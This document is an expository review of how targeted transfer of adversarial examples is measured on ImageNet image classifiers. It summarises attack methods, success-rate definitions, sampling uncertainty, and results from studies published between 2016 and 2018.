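# Measuring targeted transfer of adversarial examples on ImageNet: first estimates and evaluation protocols

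## Adversarial examples, transfer and the parts of a measurement

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In photographs, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that such images also transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one model often fools another model that was not used to build it. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any error, and targeted if the attacker wants the model to predict one chosen wrong label, the target class. On ImageNet, untargeted images transfer easily, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, found that targeted images built on a single model almost never make another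 model predict the target class.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifiers at issue here sort photographs into 1,000 of its categories, many of them breeds of dog. Such a classifier takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 255 (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), and computes a probability $p(k \mid x)$ for each of the 1,000 labels $k$. Its answer is the label with the highest probability:

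$$f(x) = \arg\max_k \; p(k \mid x)$$

How an attacker goes about changing that answer depends on what he has in hand. If he holds the model itself, he can compute its gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the model's output changes as that value changes. If he can only send images to somebody else's service, he has no gradient to follow. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call full knowledge of the model the white-box case. They split the black-box case in two, according to whether the attacker may query the model while he works. Transfer matters most where he may not. He then builds the image on a model of his own, the source model, and sends it to the one he wants to fool, the victim model. (Many papers say "surrogate" for the source model and "target model" for the victim model, which invites confusion with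 the target class.)

### Building the image

The simplest method takes one step, and it comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$ be the cost of label $y$, which is near zero when the model is sure of $y$ and grows as the probability of $y$ falls. With $y$ the true label, the untargeted attack is

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

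The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips the results to the range from 0 to 255.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this crude method works by starting with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many tiny shifts add up to a large one. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the method to work on them too.

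To aim at a target class $t$, the attacker swaps the label and reverses the sign, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, do:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

Every value now moves in the direction that lowers the cost of $t$, which is to say that it raises the probability of $t$. A single step relies on the gradient at the clean image remaining a good guide all the way to the end of the step. Often it does not, and the remedy is to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write this iterative attack as

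$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_m - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_m, t)\big) \big\}$$

Each round starts from the current image $x_m$, moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ towards the target class, and then applies the clipping function, which pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255:

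$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\} = \min\big\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\big\}$$

They set $\alpha = 1$ and ran $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\varepsilon)$ steps, which comes to 20 steps at $\varepsilon = 16$. This rule of thumb allows enough steps for a pixel value to reach the limit while keeping the computation manageable. They targeted the least-likely class, the label to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

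The extra steps make the attack much more successful on the source model. In the *Scale* experiments, the one-step untargeted attack caused errors on about 63% to 69% of images for any $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32, whereas the iterative attack on the least-likely class caused errors on more than 99%. With enough steps, the iterative attack also nearly always reaches the chosen label, according to the competition report. A low targeted rate on a victim model therefore does not normally mean that the attack failed on the source model.

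### How large the change is

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is a cap on each pixel value separately. For every position $j$ in the image,

$$|x^{adv}_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon$$

Kurakin and colleagues kept their experiments with printed photographs to budgets of at most 16, about 6% of the pixel range, on the ground that people see such a change as slight noise if they see it at all. Other authors report the typical change instead of the largest one. The usual figure is the root mean square deviation, or RMSD:

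$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x^{adv}_j - x_j\big)^2}$$

RMSD cannot exceed the largest change to any pixel value. If no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the mean squared change is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so its square root is at most $\varepsilon$. RMSD equals $\varepsilon$ only when every value changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, as in the one-step attack on an image with no values close to 0 or 255.

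An image can have an RMSD of 16 and still exceed a budget of 16. If a quarter of its values change by 32 and the rest stay the same, the RMSD is 16, but the largest change is twice the budget. The single-model images of Liu and colleagues have an average RMSD of about 23, so some pixel values must have changed by at least about 23. These images therefore exceed a budget of 16, and success rates measured on them are not directly comparable with rates measured at $\varepsilon = 16$.

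Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. The iterative attack fixes the budget, and the image it produces may or may not work. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the outcome, a given wrong label from the source model, and searched for the smallest change that produces it. Such an image lies only just inside the wrong label's region on the source model, so one would expect it to be fragile on any other model. Papers use different pixel scales too. Many divide pixel values by 255, so a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale equals 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

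### Two success rates

Take $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, one source model $s$ and one victim model $v$. The attacker uses $s$ to turn each $x_i$ into an adversarial image $x_i^{adv}$. The untargeted success rate is the share of these images to which the victim gives any wrong label:

$$U(s \to v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_v(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big]$$

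For the targeted success rate the attacker fixes a target class $t_i \neq y_i$ for each image beforehand, and only that label counts:

$$T(s \to v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_v(x_i^{adv}) = t_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues call $T$ the matching rate. They report the complement of $U$, the victim's remaining accuracy, instead of $U$ itself, so a low number in their untargeted tables means a strong attack.

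Because $t_i$ is never the true label, every targeted hit is also an untargeted success, so $T$ cannot exceed $U$ on the same set of adversarial images. Researchers usually compare the two on different sets, though, because they build untargeted images by pushing away from $y$ and targeted ones by pushing towards $t$. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that the distinction disappears when there are only two labels, since the only wrong label is the target. The difference grows with the number of labels, because an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label and a targeted attack with only one.

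### What chance would give

Suppose an attack always makes the victim misclassify the image but doesn't affect which wrong label it outputs, and the attacker drew the target class uniformly at random from the 999 wrong ones. The victim's label then matches the target with probability 1/999, or about 0.1%. This holds even if the victim outputs some wrong labels more often than others, because the target was drawn at random.

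If the attacker picks the target some other way, the figure is only a guide, because errors tend to concentrate in a few labels. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), a commercial classifier of handwritten digits increasingly labelled the attack images as 4 or 8 as the budget grew. Even an attack that isn't aimed at such a class will produce some hits on it, but it will produce almost none on a class that no other class resembles.

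At the chance rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 images should produce about one accidental hit, and a test on 100 images will usually produce none. Liu and colleagues added random noise to 100 images, and none of their five models returned the target class for any of them. This is consistent with chance, but 100 images are too few to measure a rate that low, because a single hit already gives a rate of 1%, ten times the chance rate.

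Untargeted success has no comparable limit. Any wrong label will do, so a victim that answered at random would count as fooled 999 times in 1,000. The baseline for an untargeted rate is the victim's ordinary error, which varies from model to model. Szegedy and colleagues' results for random noise illustrate this. Moderate noise caused no errors in two small digit-reading networks and errors on 18.3% of images in a crude linear classifier, but that classifier already misread 21% of the images without noise.

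The same thing happens on ImageNet. In the *Scale* paper, Kurakin and colleagues used two copies of the Inception v3 network that differed only in their random starting point and the order of training. They made least-likely-class images with one copy and tested them on the other, which mislabelled 32% of them. It would have mislabelled about 22% of the clean photographs anyway. The rate fell to 13% when they counted only images that the first copy had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

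### Transfer before ImageNet

Work on transfer before Liu and colleagues mostly used small datasets and counted any misclassification as a success. Szegedy and colleagues did aim their attack at a chosen label. On ImageNet they used it directly against AlexNet, an early deep network, and turned every example they displayed into an "ostrich". Their transfer tables, however, cover only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten labels, and give the share of images that a second network misclassified. Images built for one small network caused errors on 26.2% of cases in a differently shaped network trained on the same half of the data, and on 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, against roughly 2.5% for noise of similar size. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also used MNIST, testing several families of classifier, and their formula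 counts every image whose label changes, regardless of the new label. In the attack on the commercial digit classifier, "transferability" also means the victim's misclassification rate, which was 84.24% at a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. A related experiment on 43 kinds of traffic sign used the same measure. Goodfellow and colleagues came closest to measuring targeted transfer when they checked whether a second MNIST model made the same mistake as the first. Where both erred, a simple linear classifier agreed with the first network 84.6% of the time and another simple model 54.3%, far above the one in nine expected by chance with ten labels. But nobody had chosen the shared label in advance, and results with ten labels are a poor guide to results with ImageNet's thousand.

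### The choices in a measurement

The formula for $T$ is short, and it leaves open nearly everything that determines the number. Anyone who reports a targeted success rate on ImageNet has settled the following, whether or not the paper mentions it:

1. The criterion. $T$ asks for the target class in first place, but some authors accept it anywhere among the victim's five highest-scoring labels (a top-5 match), and some drop images on which the attack had already failed on the source model.
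2. The target class, which may be random, the least-likely class, or a label picked by hand.
3. The images: how many, from where, and whether the victim classified them correctly to begin with.
4. The perturbation budget, and whether it limits the largest change or the typical one.
5. The number of steps. A rule that stops at 20 may stop before the rate on the victim model has finished rising.
6. The models, meaning which source goes with which victim, and whether the attacker used one source model or several at once (an ensemble attack).
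7. The averaging. Five models make 20 ordered pairs of different models, plus five cases in which source and victim are the same. If the attack always succeeds on its own source model and reaches 1% everywhere else, the average is 1% without those five cases and 20.8% with them.

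## The first ImageNet estimates, 2016 to 2018

Liu and colleagues measured untargeted and targeted transfer on the same photographs, using the same five networks and nearly the same distortion. They said nobody had previously tested whether the attacker's chosen label transfers along with the misclassification.

### Five networks and 100 photographs

They downloaded five networks already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design but differ in the number of layers, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. The networks' top prediction was correct for between 68.3% (VGG-16) and 74.6% (ResNet-152) of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which were not used in training.

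The researchers drew 100 photographs at random from the images in that set that all five networks classify correctly. Because the networks label the originals correctly, any error on an altered image comes from the alteration. The restriction also favours easy photographs, since it excludes at least the 31.7% of the validation set that VGG-16 mislabels. For each photograph, the researchers picked by hand one target class far in meaning from the true label, such as sea lion for a pug, hamster for broccoli or window screen for a viaduct.

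The attack starts from the photograph $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises one of two losses on the source model:

$$-\log\big(1-p(y\mid x')\big)\ \ \text{(untargeted)} \qquad\qquad -\log p(t\mid x')\ \ \text{(targeted)}$$

The untargeted loss falls to zero as the probability of the true label $y$ falls to zero, and the targeted loss falls to zero as the probability of the target class $t$ approaches one. Liu and colleagues minimised these losses with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value to its recent gradients. They ran it for 100 steps, by which point the loss had stopped falling.

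The general objective includes a penalty on the distance from $x$. They set this penalty to zero because they found that Adam stays near its starting point anyway. The change to each pixel value therefore has no cap, and the distortion depends on the learning rate, which scales every step. At a learning rate of 0.125, the untargeted images had an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6. These images always fooled their source model but fooled other models at most 16% of the time. Raising the learning rate to 4 increased the RMSD to about 23, and the main results use this higher rate.

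### The two matrices

Each row below is a source model and each column a victim model. A cell gives the untargeted success rate and then the targeted success rate, both in per cent. (The untargeted figure is 100 minus the accuracy in the original table.)

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
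| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | – | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | – | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | – | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | – |

Across the 20 pairs of source and victim models, the victims mislabeled 61% to 95% of the untargeted images and assigned the target class to 0% to 4% of the targeted images. In total, the untargeted attack caused a wrong label in 1,593 of 2,000 trials (80%), and the targeted attack produced the target class in 31 of 2,000 (1.6%). Both attacks succeeded on all 100 images when tested on their own source models.

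The 31 hits still exceed the two expected at the chance rate of 1 in 999. Fifteen of them came from the six pairs in which source and victim were both ResNets, a success rate of 2.5%, against 1.1% for the other 14 pairs. Untargeted transfer barely differs between the two groups (81% between ResNets, 79% elsewhere), and Liu and colleagues remark that an image built on one ResNet does not necessarily fool another ResNet better than it fools a different kind of network. The hit counts alone are weak evidence of a family effect in targeted transfer, but the looser top-5 criterion shows the same pattern.

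### More distortion, looser matching and random noise

Liu and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with a larger learning rate, in case the low transfer rate was only due to too little distortion. This raised the RMSD by a third, to about 31. Transfer rates to other models ranged from 0% to 5%, and the 20 pairs together gave 30 hits, one fewer than before.

Counting a top-5 match instead of a first-place match raises the rates at RMSD 23 to between 1% and 11%. The average is 4.4%, nearly three times the first-place average. The chance rate rises fivefold, from 0.1% to about 0.5%, because five labels now count. The family effect is also clearer, with average rates of 8.5% between ResNets and 2.6% for the other pairs. At RMSD 31 the highest top-5 rate was 10%.

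As a control for the untargeted figures, the researchers added 100 different patterns of Gaussian noise to each photograph, at several strengths. At an RMSD of 23.6, the five networks mislabelled between 14% and 33% of the noisy images, compared with 61% to 95% of the adversarial ones. Most of the untargeted success therefore comes from the direction of the change, and some from its size alone. The noise never produced the target label.

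### Why a single step misses the target

The one-step attack almost always fails to reach the target class, even when the attacker has access to the model. Liu and colleagues tested a version that moves along the gradient instead of its sign, at an RMSD of about 23.6. It reached the target class on 1% of images on each source model and on 0% to 2% on the other models. The Adam-based attack had reached it on every image on the source models.

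The reason is that the attack computes one direction and then chooses only the distance, so every candidate image lies on a straight line through the photograph. The attack can succeed only if that line crosses a region in which the model outputs the target class. To see how many labels are within reach, the researchers mapped the labels on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the direction of VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The plane contained 10 labels each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, 9 for ResNet-50, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. For any of these models, at most 2.1% of ImageNet's 1,000 labels appear in the plane, and a line in the plane cannot cross more labels than the plane contains.

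They call this a partial explanation, which is fair because the map covers a single photograph and its main axis follows the untargeted gradient, whereas a targeted step follows the gradient of the chosen class.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that the one-step targeted attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on its own source model, at every setting and across 18 ImageNet networks. Its success rate fell as the perturbation budget grew, as one would expect if a longer step only moves the image further from where the gradient was valid. Ten small steps were enough for a very good targeted success rate on all 18 networks.

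### Four source models instead of one

An image that gives the target class on several models at once ought to be likelier to give it on one more. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into an attack by averaging the probabilities of $k$ source models:

$$\min_{x'}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\, p_i(t\mid x')\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \tfrac{1}{k}$$

They held out each of the five networks in turn, built adversarial images on the other four, and tested the images on the held-out network. At each of 100 steps, they computed an Adam update for each source model, with a learning rate of 8, and added the four updates to the image. The RMSD was 30 to 31, well above the 23 in the main single-model results, so the fair comparison is with the single-model control at RMSD 31.

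| Victim model | Best single source, RMSD 23 | Best single source, RMSD 31 | Other four models together, RMSD 30 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Distortion alone cannot explain the rise to between 11% and 46%, since no single source exceeded 5% at the same RMSD. Computation also increased, from 100 gradients per image to 400. This is a less likely cause because the single-model loss had already levelled off by step 100, although the rate on the victim could still have been rising.

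The rates were again highest when the ensemble included models related to the victim. They were highest for the three ResNets, each attacked with an ensemble that included the other two, and lowest for GoogLeNet, which had no related model in its ensemble. The ensemble's targeted rates were still far below its untargeted ones. Untargeted images built on four models left the fifth with at most 6% accuracy, at an RMSD of only 17.

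The ensemble images did not always work on the models used to build them. The four source models returned the target class on 63% to 99% of images. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss does not require each individual model to predict the target, and a small calculation supports this. If three models are certain of the target and the fourth gives it no probability, the average probability is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so fooling the fourth as well would reduce the loss only slightly. VGG-16 returned the target on 97% to 99% of images whenever it was among the sources, and no other network exceeded 90%.

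Using several models did not help the one-step attack, which stayed at 0% to 1% on every network. Liu and colleagues again point to the small number of labels that lie along a single line. The gradients of different models were also nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of 0.01 to 0.04. (Two random directions in an image of 150,528 values would typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{150528} \approx \pm 0.003$, so the agreement is slight but probably real.) If four gradients are at right angles to one another and about equal in length, their sum has a cosine of about 0.5 with each of them, so a short step along the sum lowers each model's loss only about half as much as an equally long step along that model's own gradient.

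Maps of the labels around the anemone-fish photograph suggest why targeted and non-targeted transfer differ so much. The region that a network labels correctly has nearly the same boundary on all five networks, so a perturbation that takes the image out of this region on one network tends to do so on the others. Further out, the networks give different labels. For the ensemble without ResNet-101, the regions labelled as the target class nearly coincide on the four source models. The target region on ResNet-101 has almost the same centre but is much smaller, so an image can lie well inside the target region for all four sources and outside it for ResNet-101. The maps illustrate the transfer rates but do not explain them in detail, and they again cover only one photograph.

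### Agreement on labels nobody chose

Different models also sometimes give an untargeted adversarial image the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this with ten labels, and Liu and colleagues found it with a thousand. For each pair of networks, Liu and colleagues looked at the untargeted images built on VGG-16 that both networks mislabelled. The two networks gave the same wrong label to 13% to 40% of these images.

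Part of the agreement comes from wrong labels that the networks choose often. "Jigsaw puzzle" alone was the answer on 7% to 15% of the images, depending on the network. But such labels explain only a little of the agreement. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 agreed on 23% of the images, and would have agreed on fewer than 5% if each had picked wrong labels independently, with the frequencies that the researchers list.

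The pairs that include VGG-16 can be compared directly with the targeted matrix. Converted to counts, ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 each repeated VGG-16's own wrong label on 15 of the 100 untargeted images, GoogLeNet on 16 and ResNet-50 on 19. When the researchers instead aimed VGG-16's images at a hand-picked label, the same four networks returned it on 2, 1, 1 and 2 images. The wrong label that an untargeted image receives on the source model transfers about ten times as often as a distant label that the attacker picks. Studies that report only untargeted rates miss this difference, and *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many large comparisons never look at which wrong labels the images receive.

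### A commercial classifier

Liu and colleagues also tested their images on Clarifai, a commercial image classification service whose model and training data they did not know. For the targeted test, they submitted 100 images built on VGG-16 and 100 built on the ensemble without ResNet-152. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so they judged whether its answers were close to the target class instead of requiring an exact match. The answers were close for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. For example, Clarifai labeled a pug aimed at "sea lion" as "sea seal" and "ocean", and rose hips aimed at "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine) as "Buddha" and "temple". Answers unrelated to the true label were much more common, at 57% for the VGG-16 images and 76% for the ensemble images.

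The researchers describe the measure as subjective. Clarifai returns a list of labels for each image, so the criterion is closer to a generous top-5 match than to a top-1 match. The two sets of images also differ in distortion, with an RMSD of 23.6 for the VGG-16 images and 30.7 for the ensemble images. The control at RMSD 31 suggests that this difference matters little on ImageNet networks, but it does not cover Clarifai.

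### What 100 images can show

With only 100 images, the random choice of images can shift a measured rate by several percentage points. An exact 95% interval for $k$ hits in $n$ images measures this uncertainty. Its lower end is the true rate at which $k$ or more hits would occur with probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the true rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur with the same probability. For no hits in 100 images, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves $(1-p)^{100} = 0.025$, which gives $p = 3.6\%$.

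| Hits in 100 images | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 4 | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| 46 | 36.0% to 56.3% |

The lowest and highest entries in the single-model matrix, 0 and 4 hits, have overlapping intervals, so the matrix gives no ground for ranking individual sources or victims. If all 20 pairs had the same true rate of 1.6%, one would expect about four pairs with no hits and one or two with at least four. The matrix has one pair with no hits and one with four. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 2% would require about 2,300 images for each rate.

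Sampling error is too small to explain the main results. The interval for 46 hits starts at 36%, far above any single-source rate. Even on GoogLeNet, where the ensemble did worst, it got 11 hits, compared with at most 1 from a single source. The Clarifai intervals don't overlap either, at 0.2% to 7.0% for 2 hits and 11% to 27% for 18, so that difference also holds if one accepts the judging. These intervals account only for which photographs were drawn. If someone else had chosen the 100 target classes, the rates might have been different, by an amount that can't be estimated from the counts.

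### Larger samples in 2017 and 2018

The studies that followed used ten to fifty times as many images, but several of them concentrated on untargeted transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, tested 1,000 images that all seven of their networks label correctly, at a budget of 16. Their attack keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps in the direction of that sum, which steadies its course:

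$$g_{m+1} = \mu\, g_m + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_m, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_m, y)\rVert_1}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and ten steps, the momentum iterative attack fooled ordinarily trained victims on 36% to 70% of images, compared with 16% to 38% for the plain iterative attack. The team that developed it won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, but its main transfer matrix covers only the untargeted attack. Another competition team, described in the report by Kurakin and colleagues, fooled a held-out network on about 92% of images but concluded that its targeted attack "does not transfer well".

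Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges*, did count target hits. They made adversarial images from 1,000 validation photographs using Inception v3 and tested them on AlexNet, ResNet-34, a DenseNet and VGG-19. Two of their attacks, L-BFGS and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for a small change that produces the wrong label, and the other two take repeated gradient steps. The table gives the range over the four victims. Distortion here is the average absolute change per pixel value, which is never larger than the RMSD.

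| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted, on the source model | Average change (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 34–47% | 0.1–0.3% | 85.4% | 8.9 |
| Iterative with momentum | 45–60% | 0–0.5% | 99.3% | 13.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3–5% | 0% | 93.2% | 0.8 |
| L-BFGS | – | 0.2–0.3% | 96.1% | 1.0 |

Over the four victim models, the plain iterative attack scored 7 targeted hits in 4,000 trials and the momentum attack scored 12. Chance would give about 4, so the 7 could easily be luck and the 12 probably isn't, but both rates are too low to be useful to an attacker. Momentum raised the untargeted success rate on every victim but changed the targeted rate by only a few images.

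These targeted rates are several times lower than the 1.6% average that Liu and colleagues found. Smaller distortion and the choice of source model may both contribute to the difference. For the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, Zhang and Li report a transfer rate of 4.3% to AlexNet. But Su and colleagues list AlexNet's accuracy on validation images as 56.9%, so it should mislabel about 43% of randomly chosen photographs with no attack at all. Zhang and Li must have left out the images that AlexNet already mislabelled, or corrected for them in some other way.

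The plain iterative attack from a single source, which had a rate of one or two per cent in 2016, had a similar rate in later work. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports 32.63% from VGG-19 to a WideResNet, using a network trained to produce the perturbations. It gives this as 16 times the rate of the iterative attack, which therefore reached about 2%.

Su and colleagues covered the most pairs, 306 ordered pairs from 18 networks. They attacked up to 1,000 validation images per network, leaving out those that the source model mislabels. They aimed at a random class and, separately, at the least-likely class. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class was among the model's top five predictions, and they divided by all the images they had built, including those that had failed on the source model. Some networks accept images of different sizes,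 and resizing an adversarial image weakens it considerably, so they cropped images that were too large and put a white border around those that were too small.

In the heatmaps of transfer rates, targeted transfer was well below untargeted transfer throughout, even though the iterative attack had a budget of up to 76.5. Images built on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best in both the targeted and untargeted tests, while images built on most other networks transferred mainly within their own family. Transfer sometimes worked better in one direction. For example, untargeted images built on VGG-16 readily fooled Inception-v2, but images built on Inception-v2 were much less effective against VGG-16.

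Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, supply the ensemble numbers that the heatmaps lack. For each experiment they drew 5,000 photographs that all the networks involved label correctly. Their targeted attacks used several source models, a budget of 20, and 20 steps of size 15, because they found that targeted attacks need much larger steps than untargeted ones. They compared the ordinary iterative attack with a variant that replaces each gradient by an average over $m = 20$ noisy copies of the current image:

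$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(x+\xi_i,\, t), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 15^2 I)$$

The idea is that a single network's gradient fluctuates sharply from one point to the next in ways that other networks do not share, and that averaging removes these fluctuations. Each cell gives the top-1 targeted success rate (%) for the ordinary attack, then for the averaged one.

| Source models | VGG-16 | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
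|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | 2.6 / 14.1 | 2.6 / 10.5 | 11.9 / 34.5 | 11.6 / 37.1 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | 12.8 / 35.0 | 10.8 / 29.1 | 36.8 / 57.3 | 30.3 / 55.2 |
| VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 | 42.1 / 72.1 | (a source) | 22.2 / 47.9 | 10.1 / 35.1 |

Samples of this size make even the low rates precise: the interval for 2.6% of 5,000 images runs from about 2.2% to 3.1%, so the differences between cells are real. The family effect, which rested on a handful of hits in 2016, is now clear. The last two rows differ only in that two VGGs replace ResNet-101 among the sources. This change raises the ordinary attack's targeted rate from 12.8% to 42.1% on VGG-16 and lowers it from 30.3% to 10.1% on ResNet-152. An ensemble attack's targeted rate therefore depends heavily on whether the sources include a model from the victim's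 family.

Averaging the gradient raised every entry, but the averaged attack computed 20 gradients at each step and the ordinary attack only one. Wu and colleagues also compared the attacks with equal numbers of gradients, in untargeted tests on single source models, and the averaged attack still did better. They report the targeted results as top-5 rates in the main text because they considered the top-1 rates too low to show the improvement well. The ordinary attack's top-5 rates range from 7.7% to 62.2%, and its top-1 rates from 2.6% to 42.1%.

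They disagree with Su and colleagues about the best source model. In their single-model untargeted tests, images built on VGG networks were the weakest against ResNets and DenseNets. Images built on VGG-13 fooled ResNet-152 14.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for images built on DenseNet-121. Their VGGs use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and is absent from the original design. Their perturbation budget was also 15, far below the largest that Su and colleagues used. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but neither study isolates the cause.

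## What counts as a success

One set of adversarial images can give very different success rates, because researchers count different outcomes on the victim model and divide by different totals. In an invented example, an attacker alters 1,000 photographs that both models label correctly, aiming each at its own target class. The source model outputs the target class for 900 of the 1,000 altered images. The victim model mislabels 620 of the 1,000. It ranks the target class first for 30 images, all among the 900, and in its top five for 90.

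| Rate | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 620 / 1,000 | How often does the victim mislabel these images? |
| 3% | 30 / 1,000 | How often does the victim output the label the attacker wanted? |
| 3.3% | 30 / 900 | How often does it do so if the attacker sends only images that already worked on the source model? |
| 9% | 90 / 1,000 | How often is the wanted label among the victim's five best guesses? |

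Only 30 of the 620 errors (4.8%) match the label the attacker wanted. A "transfer rate" of 62% for this targeted attack would be correct as an error rate, but a reader who took it for the targeted success rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of about 20. The other two rates are 3% and 3.3%, and they are close only because the attack nearly always worked on the source model.

### A targeted attack scored as plain error

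Some of the earliest ImageNet transfer figures for a targeted attack are the same kind of figure as the 62%. In the *Scale* paper, Kurakin and colleagues aimed an iterative attack at the least-likely class and compared it with two untargeted attacks, one single-step and one iterative. The four networks were two copies of Inception v3, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each ordered pair of networks, they altered 1,000 photographs at a budget of 16.

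Each pair of source and victim models has two rates. The transfer rate is the share of images the victim mislabels among those that the source model labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This is the success rate of an attacker who checks each image on his own model before sending it. The error rate is the victim's errors divided by all 1,000 images, as if the attacker sent everything. The table gives the range over the 12 pairs of different models. In the top-5 columns, an image counts as an error only if the true label is missing from the five highest-scoring labels.

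| Attack | Error on its own source | Transfer rate | Error rate | Transfer rate, top-5 | Error rate, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% | 36–51% | 22–30% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% | 10–18% | 13–19% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% | 4–8% | 9–13% |

An image passes the filter if the source model gives it any wrong label, and it counts as transferred if the victim also gives it a wrong label, even a different one. The targeted success rate among the filtered images is therefore at most the 9% to 15% in the last row, and the single-source results of Liu and colleagues suggest that it is near zero.

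The two rates in the last row differ because the networks make mistakes even without an attack, as with the two Inception v3 copies earlier (13% against 32%). The 13% there was only about 100 images, so roughly 220 of the 320 errors were on photographs that the source copy had misclassified before they were altered.

In the top-5 figures for the one-step attack, the transfer rate is instead higher than the error rate, at 36% to 51% compared with 22% to 30%. This attack pushes the true label out of the source model's top five on only 40% to 55% of images. The filter removes the other images from the total, which raises the transfer rate.

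Kurakin and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks, and they suggest that the better an attack fools its source model, the worse it may transfer. The least-likely-class attack shows this pattern most strongly, but it differs from the others in its aim as well as its number of steps, so it isn't a clean test. The two untargeted rows are a fairer comparison, and they show the same pattern less strongly.

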